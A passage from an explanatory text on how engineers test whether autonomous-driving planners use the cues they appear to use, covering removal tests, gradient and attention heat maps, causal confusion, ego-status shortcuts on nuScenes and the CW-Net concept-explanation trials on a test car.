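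The research system UniAD made a related arrangement popular. Guan and colleagues call it a conceptual turning point. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), which introduced UniAD, argues that planning straight from sensors, without supervised perception and prediction, is inadequate for safety and interpretability. But the embeddings that UniAD's parts exchange include queries, each of which stands for one object or piece of the map. The paper's supplement explains that earlier forecasting modules took detected boxes and maps as input, while UniAD's takes the queries and the bird's-eye-view features. The box a person sees is decoded from a query, and the forecasting module uses the query rather than the box.

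The same caution applies to any commercial system whose planner receives embeddings alongside readable outputs, as Waymo's does. Suppose the screen shows the pedestrian at the kerb and a correct forecast that she will step out, and the car waits. It may have waited because the van's brake lights were on, which the display doesn't show, rather than because of the pedestrian. If so, it might not wait for the next pedestrian who steps out beside a van whose lights are off.

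Designers can avoid this by making the readable output the planner's actual input. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* feeds its occupancy layers into an interpretable cost function, so changing a layer changes the costs. Engineers then have much better grounds for saying why the planner made a choice, though they may still not know why the network marked a particular cell as occupied. The familiar drawback is that the planner never receives anything the layers omit.

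### Changing an output and watching the plan

Engineers can test whether an output matters by altering or removing it, rerunning the planner and checking whether the plan changes. In some designs, the answer is known in advance. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) trained perception, prediction and planning modules together but ran them in parallel, with no module depending on another's output. The team can switch off modules while the system is running to make it faster. Turning off the head that draws the boxes would leave the plan unchanged, though joint training on boxes may still have improved the features the planner uses. *DriveTransformer* (2025) criticizes the PARA-Drive experiments for all being open-loop.

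*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) removed the usual perception modules and their hand-labelled boxes. Its planner had a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. This is only a benchmark result, but it suggests a planner can do well without the outputs that people would use to inspect it.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) fed blank camera images to a planner that also received the car's own speed and acceleration. Perception broke down completely, yet the plans stayed largely the same. This is partly because most of the recordings used in the test show cars driving straight ahead, where current speed is an excellent predictor of the car's path over the next three seconds. Even so, an engineer looking at accurate boxes around detected objects would have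 learned almost nothing about why that planner chose its path.

In *CADET* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues at the carmaker Geely ran a finer version, one object at a time. They used the planner from *SparseDrive* (2024), a research system that detects objects and maps the road, then predicts and plans in parallel. The planner receives the embeddings of the 50 objects detected with most confidence. For each of 4,016 objects in 81 frames, the researchers set the object's embedding to zero, reran the planner and measured how far the plan moved. They used a separate formula to judge whether each object could physically affect the car, based on its position, speed, type and detection confidence.

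Removing a relevant object changed the plan by 0.046 on average, on a relative scale, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The planner therefore depended about nine and a half times as much on the objects that should matter, which is reassuring. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as removing a typical relevant one. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of occasionally severe shortcuts. The comparison is a little unfair, because it compares the largest of several dozen values with an average.

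The relevance formula can also be wrong. It gives little weight to objects more than two metres to either side of the car's path. While our car waits behind the van, a cyclist in the opposite lane would probably be outside that range, even though the cyclist is the best reason to wait. Engineers still need some standard of this kind, because the removal test shows what a plan depends on but not whether it should. In a synthetic test where Guo and colleagues had planted a habit of braking for mailboxes, only about a third of the objects flagged by the removal test alone were real shortcuts. With the formula added, 95% were.

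Removing an object's embedding can also remove more information than removing its box. If the plan changes when the van's embedding is set to zero, the planner was using something in that embedding, but it could have been the van's position, its hazard lights or a bit of background that the network stored with it.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a driving model's internal layers where another vehicle would be in one to four seconds. When a reading was wrong, they edited the layer until the probe gave the right answer, and the model's planned path often became safer. This suggests that the model used the forecast in planning. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers also used a probe to read the plan, and an edit may change more than the forecast. In near-collisions, the models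 often registered the critical vehicle too late, which a good average score would hide.

None of these experiments changed only a readable output. *Seeing Is Not Steering* comes closer, using a vision-language model that writes a structured sheet of facts about the scene. In one version, an explicit check removes or shortens candidate trajectories that conflict with those facts. The comparison includes one control that uses facts from another scene and another that changes the same frames without using any facts. These controls matter because shortening a trajectory can make it safer regardless of why it was shortened. If facts from another scene improve the driving as much as the correct facts do, the improvement doesn't come from accurate information about the scene.

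## Finding which inputs a driving decision depends on

Guo and colleagues could remove objects one at a time because their planner kept a separate embedding for each object. Many networks don't, and engineers may also want to study the effect of things that a network doesn't represent as objects, such as a shadow or a wet patch of road. Input attribution works on the raw input instead, scoring each pixel of a camera image by how much it contributed to one decision. Engineers usually display the scores as a heat map over the image.

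### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is a gradient. In training, engineers use gradients to measure how the error responds to each weight. For attribution, they hold the weights fixed and compute ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which an output F would change if pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes this rate for every pixel in a single pass.

F has to be a single number. For early systems that output only a steering angle, F was that angle. A planner that outputs a trajectory produces many numbers, so engineers must choose one to explain, such as the planned speed two seconds ahead. The map for speed may look quite different from the map for sideways position.

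A gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes to an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. In the van scene, x could be the visual evidence of a cyclist, and the output could be how firmly the planner holds the car back. At x = 2, the cyclist is in plain view, and slightly more or less evidence wouldn't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and the heat map would leave out the cyclist even though the car is waiting for them.

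Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the real input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image brightens from black to the real picture. The method averages each pixel's gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. The total change is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the increase in the output. For a whole image, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this is enough to come within 5%.

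The choice of baseline strongly affects the scores, and the same paper calls it an open research question. If the baseline is a black image, a pixel that is already black in the camera image has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero however the network uses it. The dark clothes of a cyclist at night would therefore get scores close to zero.

Attribution methods can also disagree about a function that is fully understood. Suppose a planner sets its speed past the van to the smaller of two limits, which are 1 for the gap beside the van and 3 for the oncoming traffic. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign the whole result to the gap. A rival method from cost-sharing economics assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work through the same function, acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They defended integrated gradients partly with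 proofs that no other method meets certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of conditions.

### PilotNet and the shifting test

The best-known driving case is PilotNet, a research network that Nvidia built to steer a test car. It took a single image from a front camera and output 1/r, where r is the turning radius. Five convolutional layers slid small filters across the image to detect patterns. Their output went to three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The designers meant these last three layers to work as the controller. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that outputs a trajectory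 instead.

Nvidia's engineers wanted to see in real time which parts of the image influenced the steering. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for this that takes less computation than running the network. It uses no gradients and instead averages the activations of all the filters at each convolutional layer into one map. The deepest map contains mostly relevant information but is coarse, so the method enlarges it to the size of the previous layer's map and multiplies the two point by point. It repeats this until it reaches the image. In the final map, a region is bright only if it was active at every layer.

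The maps in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) looked sensible. They highlight lane markings and the lower edges of cars but not a crosswalk line. On a street without markings they highlight the parked cars, and on another road they highlight the grass at the edge. They also highlight a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained no such vehicle in that pose.

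The team then tested whether these regions controlled the steering. They divided each image into the highlighted regions, widened by 30 pixels, and the remaining background. They shifted one part left or right, kept the other in place, and recorded the median change in steering across 200 images. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance shifted, and nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

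This is better evidence than most heat maps have, because the researchers changed the input and measured the result. But they moved all the highlighted regions together, so the plot would look the same if the lane markings produced the entire effect and the construction vehicle had no influence on the steering. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the highlighted regions together affect the steering than that any one highlighted object does.

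### Why a convincing heat map can mislead

People found the PilotNet maps persuasive partly because they highlighted lane markings and parked cars, which a human driver would also look at. But a method that only traced the edges in an image would highlight many of these conspicuous shapes too.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this worry in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputed the heat maps. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change drastically when that learning is removed. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed much the same even though the classifiers had become useless.

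VisualBackProp would fail part of this test because it computes its map from the convolutional layers alone. Randomising PilotNet's three fully connected layers would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) concludes from the same fact only that it is hard to say whether the method truly finds the regions that contribute to the output. The shifting test provides some of the missing evidence, but only for the network on which Nvidia ran it.

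Many newer driving networks are transformers, which come with a ready-made heat map. A transformer divides the image into patches and represents each one as an embedding. When the planning part of the network gathers information from the patches, it gives patch i the weight

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

leaving out a scaling constant. Here q is a list of numbers computed from the state of the plan so far, kᵢ is a list computed from patch i, and the dot product q · kᵢ is large when the two match. The weights add up to 1, and the network mixes information from the patches in those proportions. An attention map displays the weights.

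A large attention weight on the cyclist's patch means that the layer's output includes information from that patch. An engineer can't tell from the weight what the information was or whether later layers used it. Earlier layers have usually mixed information between patches already, so the embedding at the cyclist's position may also contain information about the van.

Researchers in natural language processing have disagreed about how much this matters. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different weights often produced nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that weights a model would never have produced prove little about the ones it did, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what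 one wants from an explanation. For an engineer trying to fix a driving fault, an attention map seems most useful as a hint about which part of the scene to test.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) gives further reasons for caution about heat maps. It traces decisions back to the camera images for two research planners, GTRS and iPAD, which both score many candidate trajectories. In GTRS, the convolutional layers tended to produce high attribution in the centre of the image as an artefact, which could hide the real signal. A heat map also can't locate influences such as lighting or weather, which have no particular place in the image, or show the influence of the speed reading, which isn't in the image at all. GTRS also predicts separate scores for breaking various rules, and its traffic-light score is at its maximum when the scene contains no traffic light, so a heat map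 for that score has no object to highlight.

Gradients were more useful for finding an input that did not matter. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from iPAD's predictions to its rear camera, and removing that camera left the internal features they were studying unchanged. The planner had probably learned not to rely on its rear camera. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on the same driving data have too.

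### Changing one thing in the scene

A more direct approach, suggested earlier for the van recording, is to erase the cyclist and run the planner again. Researchers call the edited picture a counterfactual image because it shows the same street with one thing changed. Engineers can paint over the object, have a generative network redraw that part of the picture, or rebuild the scene in a simulator and move things around. If nothing else in the input has changed, the edit must have caused any change in the plan.

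A heat map can't show how the car would have driven without the cyclist, because the cyclist is never removed from the image. A gradient measures only the effect of minute changes in brightness. Integrated gradients cover a larger change, from a black image to the real one, but the images in between are dimmed copies of the same street with the cyclist still in it. The PilotNet shifting test is stronger evidence than the maps it was used to check, because it was a counterfactual test, though a crude one.

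Engineers can also search in the other direction. They specify a different decision, and an algorithm looks for the smallest change to the image that would produce it, by minimising

ℓ(F(x̃), new decision) + λ · d(x̃, x)

where x̃ is the altered image, ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the new decision, d measures how far the altered image is from the original, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. If the algorithm may alter pixels freely, it tends to find faint noise that flips the decision and that no person would notice. Researchers therefore restrict the search to pictures that a generative network can produce, so that the answer is more likely to be a missing car or a traffic light of another colour. This kind of search can turn up a cause that nobody had thought to test.

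Editing an image can change more than intended. Erasing the cyclist, for example, may leave a shadow or a smear on the road. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an output may change simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data, and they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish this from a fault in the network or in the attribution method. Erasing a litter bin of similar size can serve as a control, because if that changes the plan just as much, the damage to the picture is probably responsible. In a real car, the edit must be consistent across all the cameras and from one frame to the next. Editing the images also does not change the speed reading, which is the most important input for some planners.

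### The brake light on the dashboard

The car in Chen and colleagues' survey that stays stopped because it is already stopped is an example of a wider problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with a thought experiment. Two identical networks learn to brake from the same recordings. One receives an image of the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both do well in training, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the indicator is on.

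A network that simply copies the brake indicator can look accurate on recorded driving and still fail in a real car. Suppose a driver brakes once, for three seconds, in a minute recorded at ten frames a second, and the indicator turns on and off one frame after the brake does. The network is wrong on the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends, and right on the other 598 of 600. In a real car, it never starts to brake, because the indicator comes on only after braking has begun. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard in the road as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light.

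De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and a hopping robot, and on three Atari games, rather than on the braking car. Each task and game had two versions, only one of which included the expert's previous action in the input. In the games, that action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When the networks acted for themselves, the ones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number had a lower error on the recordings but scored worse in the game.

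Wang and colleagues compared two driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than the one that did not. But when the two networks drove, the one given past positions covered little more than half the distance that the other did, and it averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

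Statistics on the recordings may not be enough to find the true causes, so researchers have to intervene. In MountainCar, once the researchers took the previous state and action into account, the true causes carried almost no further information about the expert's next action (0.013 and 0.019 bits), and the irrelevant variable carried slightly more (0.027 bits).

Their remedy trains one network under many random masks that each hide some of the inputs. The network then does trial runs under different masks, and an algorithm uses the scores to choose which inputs to keep. After tens of trial runs, this closed most of the gap in MountainCar and the hopping task. Random masking without the trial runs, a technique called dropout, helped less. In a third method, DAgger, an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels to reach similar scores in MountainCar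 and tens of thousands in the hopping task.

De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in simple settings. It also works best when the inputs are already separated into meaningful parts, which camera pixels are not. A carmaker would have to do the trial runs in a simulator, because one of the masked versions might never brake.

### Good scores without cameras

The same kind of shortcut distorted nuScenes, a driving benchmark that many researchers used for open-loop tests. It consists of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network at Baidu that received no camera or lidar data. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn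 right or go straight.

Over the next three seconds, the small network's plans were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's path. UniAD, which uses six cameras, averaged 1.03 metres. Given only past positions and headings, the small network averaged 0.97 metres, and adding acceleration cut that to 0.49. The command also helped, but it is a slightly unfair hint, because researchers on this benchmark derive it from where the recorded car goes in those three seconds.

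The small network did worse on collisions. Its plans overlapped with another road user in 0.19% of cases, compared with 0.14% for VAD, another research planner, though Zhai and colleagues note that this difference amounts to two or three cases out of 4,819. They call their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road, so its results discredit the benchmark.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* repeated the comparison without the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. "Ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and yaw angle (the direction it is pointing). The study also counted how often a plan crossed the edge of the road, which the usual scores don't measure. The figures are averages over one, two and three seconds.

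| Planner | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Crossing the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Small network, ego status and command only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD without it | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD without it | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
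| VAD with ego status, blank cameras | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD with ego status, speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |

The planner in the blank-camera test described earlier was VAD. Blanking the cameras moved its plans only 9 centimetres further from the human path, whereas halving its speed reading moved them almost three metres. The large effect of speed is weak evidence of a shortcut, since any sensible plan has to start from the car's current speed. The small effect of blanking the cameras is stronger evidence. But collisions and crossings of the road edge both rose by half or more without the camera images, so VAD was making some use of them. Distance from the human path is the most commonly quoted score, and it barely reflected this.

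A heat map did help expose the shortcut in this case. The researchers built a simple planner and displayed the activity in its bird's-eye view of the scene. The activity was mostly on the road ahead when the planner had no ego status, but was concentrated close around the car, and often behind it, when ego status was added. The researchers suspect that the network with ego status had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

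Withholding the ego status is an imperfect remedy because there are good reasons to use the car's speed in planning, and both UniAD and VAD score much worse without it. The ego status can also reach the planner indirectly, since some designs use the car's motion to line up successive camera frames. When UniAD received it only at that stage, its error still fell from 1.03 to 0.66 metres.

Another remedy is to train the planner to draw a map as well. This reduced the simple planner's collision rate at three seconds from 4.84% to 2.05% on turns, but raised it from 0.92% to 2.20% on straight roads. Turns make up only about 13% of the test, so the average got worse, and a researcher judging by the average would have discarded a change that made turning safer. NAVSIM, the newer benchmark on which GTRS and iPAD compete, addresses part of the problem by filtering out scenes that a car can handle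 by continuing at its current speed.

It is less clear how heavily the newest planners rely on ego status. Motzkus and Bernhard could read speed, acceleration and the route command from GTRS's internal features, but a planner can represent its speed without depending on it too much. They did find another shortcut, in which features that respond to a car ahead also influenced the traffic-light score, probably because a car stopped in front often means a red light. This shortcut would usually work, but it would mislead the planner if the car ahead ran a red light. In Guo and colleagues' tests on SparseDrive, irrelevant objects sometimes changed the plan as much as relevant ones, which also suggests that planners can rely on the wrong cues.

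Commercial systems could have the same problem. Tesla's network receives the car's own motion along with the video, and Elluswamy has acknowledged the risk of spurious correlations. Closed-loop testing would quickly expose a car that never starts to brake, but it might miss one that judges traffic lights partly by the car in front. Running a planner with blank cameras or a false speed reading takes little work, but Waymo, Tesla and Wayve report no such test in the public accounts described above.

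## Explaining a planner in human concepts, tested on a real car

An engineer looking at a heat map still has to work out what the network responded to in the bright patches. Concept-based explanation is meant to describe this in terms people already use. Researchers list situations, such as being close to a cyclist, collect labelled examples of each, and train part of the network to score how strongly each one applies.

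Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional built a planner that works this way and let it drive a real car. Nature published their paper on the method, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), on 2 September 2026. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) had already described the method and three trials on the car in a preprint with the same title, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Seven of the nine authors worked for Motional, including Laura Major, now its chief executive, so the company has an interest in the method's success. The paper also reports several failures of the planner.

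### The planner underneath

The planner receives a scene description, s, rather than camera images. The car's perception software produces this description, which covers the car, other road users, the map and the route. A trajectory generator proposes several candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ, and a scene encoder turns the description into an embedding, h. The planner combines h with each candidate τᵢ to get an embedding, zᵢ, which represents that trajectory in that scene. A final reward layer, R, converts zᵢ into a single number, rᵢ, and the car follows the candidate with the highest rᵢ.

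This is close to the planners described earlier that give each candidate a cost, except that here a higher number is better. The team trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving instead of writing the reward formula by hand. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for a reward that scores the human driver's choices above the alternatives. The reward therefore measures how closely a trajectory resembles what a person would do. Engineers can see how much higher waiting behind the van scored than passing it, but they can't read the reason from zᵢ.

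### Sending the decision through named scores

CW-Net takes out the reward layer and puts two new layers in its place. A concept classifier, C, converts zᵢ into a short list of scores, cᵢ, with one score for each concept. A new reward layer, R′, then computes the reward from those scores:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

Here E is the encoder that produces zᵢ. As before, the car follows the candidate with the highest reward, but R′ takes only the concept scores as input, not zᵢ.

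The team trained the two layers together and left the rest of the planner unchanged. The classifier learned from scenes labelled by type, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", so that each score would correspond to one concept. The reward layer learned to choose the trajectory that the original planner would have chosen. MIT News reports that the researchers trained the concepts in the published version on 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

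In the car, a screen shows the chosen trajectory's scores as percentages, next to a map with the detected objects and the planned path. Because zᵢ depends on the trajectory as well as the scene, waiting and passing can get different scores on the same street. Suppose our car waits behind the van because passing would take it too near the cyclist. The score for "close to cyclist" might be high for the rejected pass and low for the wait, in which case the driver would see only "approaching stopped vehicle". An engineer who wanted the actual reason would have to look up the rejected trajectory's scores too.

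Forcing a planner's decisions through a handful of named scores could easily make it drive worse. Kenny and colleagues tested for this in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. The original planner did about as well as the top entries in the nuPlan competition, though it was somewhat weak at moving off from a standstill. CW-Net scored within 1% of the original on every measure. Planners with the same average scores can still choose differently in a particular scene, so CW-Net is best thought of as a new planner that closely imitates the original, and its explanations apply to the new planner.

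### Three unexpected lessons on a test track

All the car tests took place on a closed course or a private lot, with an experienced safety driver behind the wheel and a support engineer and a researcher also in the car. The driver started each test by engaging self-driving mode and took over if the car drove unsafely. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, says the team used an earlier, experimental version of the company's planner that had "notable gaps". In each of the three situations the preprint describes, the driver was initially wrong about why the car was stopping.

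In one case, the car kept stopping just before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and parked cars were nearby. When the driver moved the car away from them by hand and re-engaged self-driving, the score fell and the car drove on. This supports the on-screen explanation, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else on the street, including the zone.

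At another spot, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone and ran the test again, and the car stopped in the same place. They lined up the curves from the two runs in time and measured the distance between them. It was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events, so the cone had clearly made no difference. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with a stopped vehicle in them. They don't identify what in the scene produced the match.

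In the most worrying trial, a cyclist crossed in front of the car, swayed about or stood still, and the car stopped safely every time. The driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The team had told the driver to engage self-driving at whatever speed felt safe, and the driver chose lower speeds as they became aware of the low score. A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the input features needed to account for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. Separate rule-based safety systems had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

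An experienced safety driver had repeatedly watched the car do the right thing and drawn a false conclusion about the planner. More successful stops would only have strengthened the mistake. Anyone could have found the gap by checking which inputs the planner received, without using CW-Net or examining the network's weights, but the team seems to have made the connection only after the trials. Even a developer with complete records of how it built a system can put people in the car who misunderstand it.

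The low score gave the driver a reason to be careful, but the engineers needed a separate investigation to find the fault. A planner that receives no information about cyclists would produce a low score, but so would a classifier that had seen too few labelled cyclists. Kenny and colleagues mention two possible reasons, a shortage of training scenes with cyclists or a training formula that failed to compensate for that shortage.

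### How far the guarantee reaches

Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful and contrast them with explanations that a language model writes after the fact. The core of the claim is sound because the reward layer uses only the concept scores, so anything that affects the choice between two candidates must do so by changing those scores. The boxes on a UniAD display don't play this role, because the later parts of that system use the embeddings instead.

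The guarantee does not cover the trial with parked cars. There, the team used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner, and the decision did not pass through it. The explanation is therefore post hoc. The evidence for it is that the score tracked the car's speed across the tests and that the car drove on when the driver moved it.

CW-Net's explanations also do not cover the whole car. In the cyclist trial, the car braked because of a system that CW-Net does not explain, and no concept in the planner triggered the braking. This contradicts Tomov's claim, in the same article that describes the trial, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can name it.

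A subtler difficulty is that a score can contain more information than its name suggests. Choosing between two ways past a van may depend on half a metre of clearance, which "close to cyclist" summarises only crudely. Yet CW-Net drove almost exactly as well as the original planner, even though its scores often disagreed with the labels. The benchmark may have been too coarse to detect what the planner lost, but it is also likely that training encoded some of the missing detail in the exact values of the scores.

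The percentages on the screen could hide such detail. In the preprint's formulas, the reward layer receives the classifier's raw scores, which are converted to percentages for people to read. Suppose the reward layer multiplies the raw cyclist score by −2, and two candidates have raw scores of −5 and −8. The sigmoid function, a standard conversion, turns these into 0.7% and 0.03%. A driver would read both as "no cyclist", but the second candidate's reward is higher by 6, which could easily decide which candidate the planner chooses.

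Engineers could test for this by rounding each score to yes or no before it reaches the reward layer. If the car drove just as well, the named concepts would be enough to account for its decisions. If it drove much worse, its decisions must have depended partly on the small differences in the scores. Engineers could also change one score at a time and see whether the car chose another trajectory, because the concept with the largest percentage on the screen may not be the one that determined the choice.

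Tomov explains the phantom stop beside the cone by saying that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle, which suggests that it internally represented a vehicle on the road ahead. The trial supports a weaker claim, because the classifier scores a scene and a trajectory together. In the training data, trajectories that slow to a halt must often have gone with scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", so a high score might partly reflect the planned stop itself. If so, an engineer who looked for the imaginary vehicle would be looking for the wrong thing.

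### Do the explanations improve people's predictions?

The paper's title refers to mental models, meaning people's ideas of what the car will do and why. One driver on a test track is weak evidence about these, particularly since the driver might have become more cautious around the cyclist for other reasons. Kenny and colleagues therefore ran an online study with 120 people, which they report in the 2024 preprint.

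Participants followed simulated versions of the three situations from the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the control group received a generic one so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 in the control group. The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 1.58), which is very large for a study of this kind.

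This result is less impressive than it looks, because people who have just read that the car stopped for nearby vehicles will naturally be less inclined to believe that it stopped for a pickup zone. They might have reacted the same way to a false explanation. Testing a third group with deliberately wrong concepts would have shown how much of the effect came from the explanations being right. Also, in all three situations the driver was wrong and the concept display suggested a better answer. In ordinary use, the driver will sometimes be right and the display misleading, and a fair test would include some of those cases.

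The published paper adds studies that come closer to measuring prediction. According to The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 people without that expertise. In another, the researchers analysed answers from 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a more demanding control than a generic explanation, because knowing that the car is slowing down already helps people predict what it will do next. The researchers reported that the concepts improved people's predictions, including for surprising events in the study of 99.

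MIT News describes the improvement as significant, but neither account gives its size or reports whether the nine experts improved as much as everyone else. If Motional's own specialists predicted the car better with the display than without it, their knowledge of the system was not enough on its own, although nine people could give only a rough indication.

Tomov's article mentions that the study of 99 used data from public roads around Las Vegas. People drove the car manually during those recordings, according to The Rundown. The study can therefore show that concepts help people anticipate events in realistic traffic, but CW-Net never controlled the car on those roads. Nobody has yet shown that the explanations reduce crashes.

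### Wrong labels, slow readers and a fixed list

In the 2024 preprint, the classifier's average accuracy on scenes held back from training was 54%. Its recall was 77%, so it detected about three-quarters of the cases where a concept applied. Its precision was only 23%, so about three in four of the concepts it reported were wrong. Some of these errors may come from the labels. If a scene is labeled only "approaching stopped vehicle" but the car is also close to a cyclist, reporting the cyclist counts as an error. The larger dataset behind the published version has several labels per scene, which should help, but The Rundown notes that its validation results still contain classification errors.

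Kenny and colleagues answer in part that an explanation can describe the planner accurately even when it is wrong about the road. On their account, the planner made the phantom stop for a vehicle that wasn't there, so a display that showed the vehicle accurately reported the planner's mistake. This is a reasonable defence of faithfulness, but it doesn't help a safety driver much. If most of the concepts on the screen don't match the street, the driver has to decide within seconds which mismatches are warnings and which are noise.

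Drivers also have little time to read the display. According to The Rundown's summary of their project page, the researchers acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract them. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres in two seconds. The stopped-vehicle score peaked only shortly before the car braked, which gave the driver little warning. The display may be more useful to an engineer replaying a test, who can stop the recording to compare scores. Kenny and colleagues expect test engineers to use it to give more precise feedback to the people who improve the planner. Tomov says that it helped the team resolve the phantom braking, but he doesn't describe the fix.

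The project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited range of scenarios and on one type of planner. Kenny and colleagues say that engineers can apply the method to any trained network without retraining it from scratch. Their own planner was a convenient case, though, because its trajectory generator works out several complete paths first, and the concept scores are only used to pick one. Tesla describes a network that takes in video and outputs steering and acceleration. A wrapper around the last step of such a network would have to derive the exact steering command from scores for concepts like "approaching stopped vehicle", and it would be surprising if performance fell by less than 1%. The method also begins after perception has finished, so it cannot explain why the car failed to detect something.

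The researchers also have to choose the concepts in advance. Suppose the planner gives the delivery van extra room because its door is open, but nobody put open doors on the list. The decision still has to pass through the listed scores, so the door's influence will appear under another concept, perhaps "close to another vehicle". An engineer reading the screen would see no sign that a concept was missing. MIT News reports that the researchers could extend the list, but each new concept needs labelled examples, and somebody has to suspect that the concept matters before collecting them. Methods that search a network for features without using labels try to avoid this requirement.

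Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that even with a complete list, CW-Net could not explain why the planner treated a scene like the stopped-vehicle scenes in its training data, only that it did. An earlier version of the method, the prototype-wrapper network, compared each new situation with specific past examples instead of general types. The researchers suggest combining the two methods, so that an engineer puzzled by the phantom stop could see which past example the planner had matched it to and look for what the two scenes had in common.

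## Explanations in words, and whether they match the decision

CW-Net can explain a decision only with the concepts on its list. A model that writes sentences has no fixed list, so it could write "waiting because the van's door is open" even if nobody had collected examples of open doors. But it lacks CW-Net's guarantee, because it can write about the door and choose its path for some other reason. How easily this can happen depends on how the designers connect the words to the driving.

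### Three ways to connect words to driving

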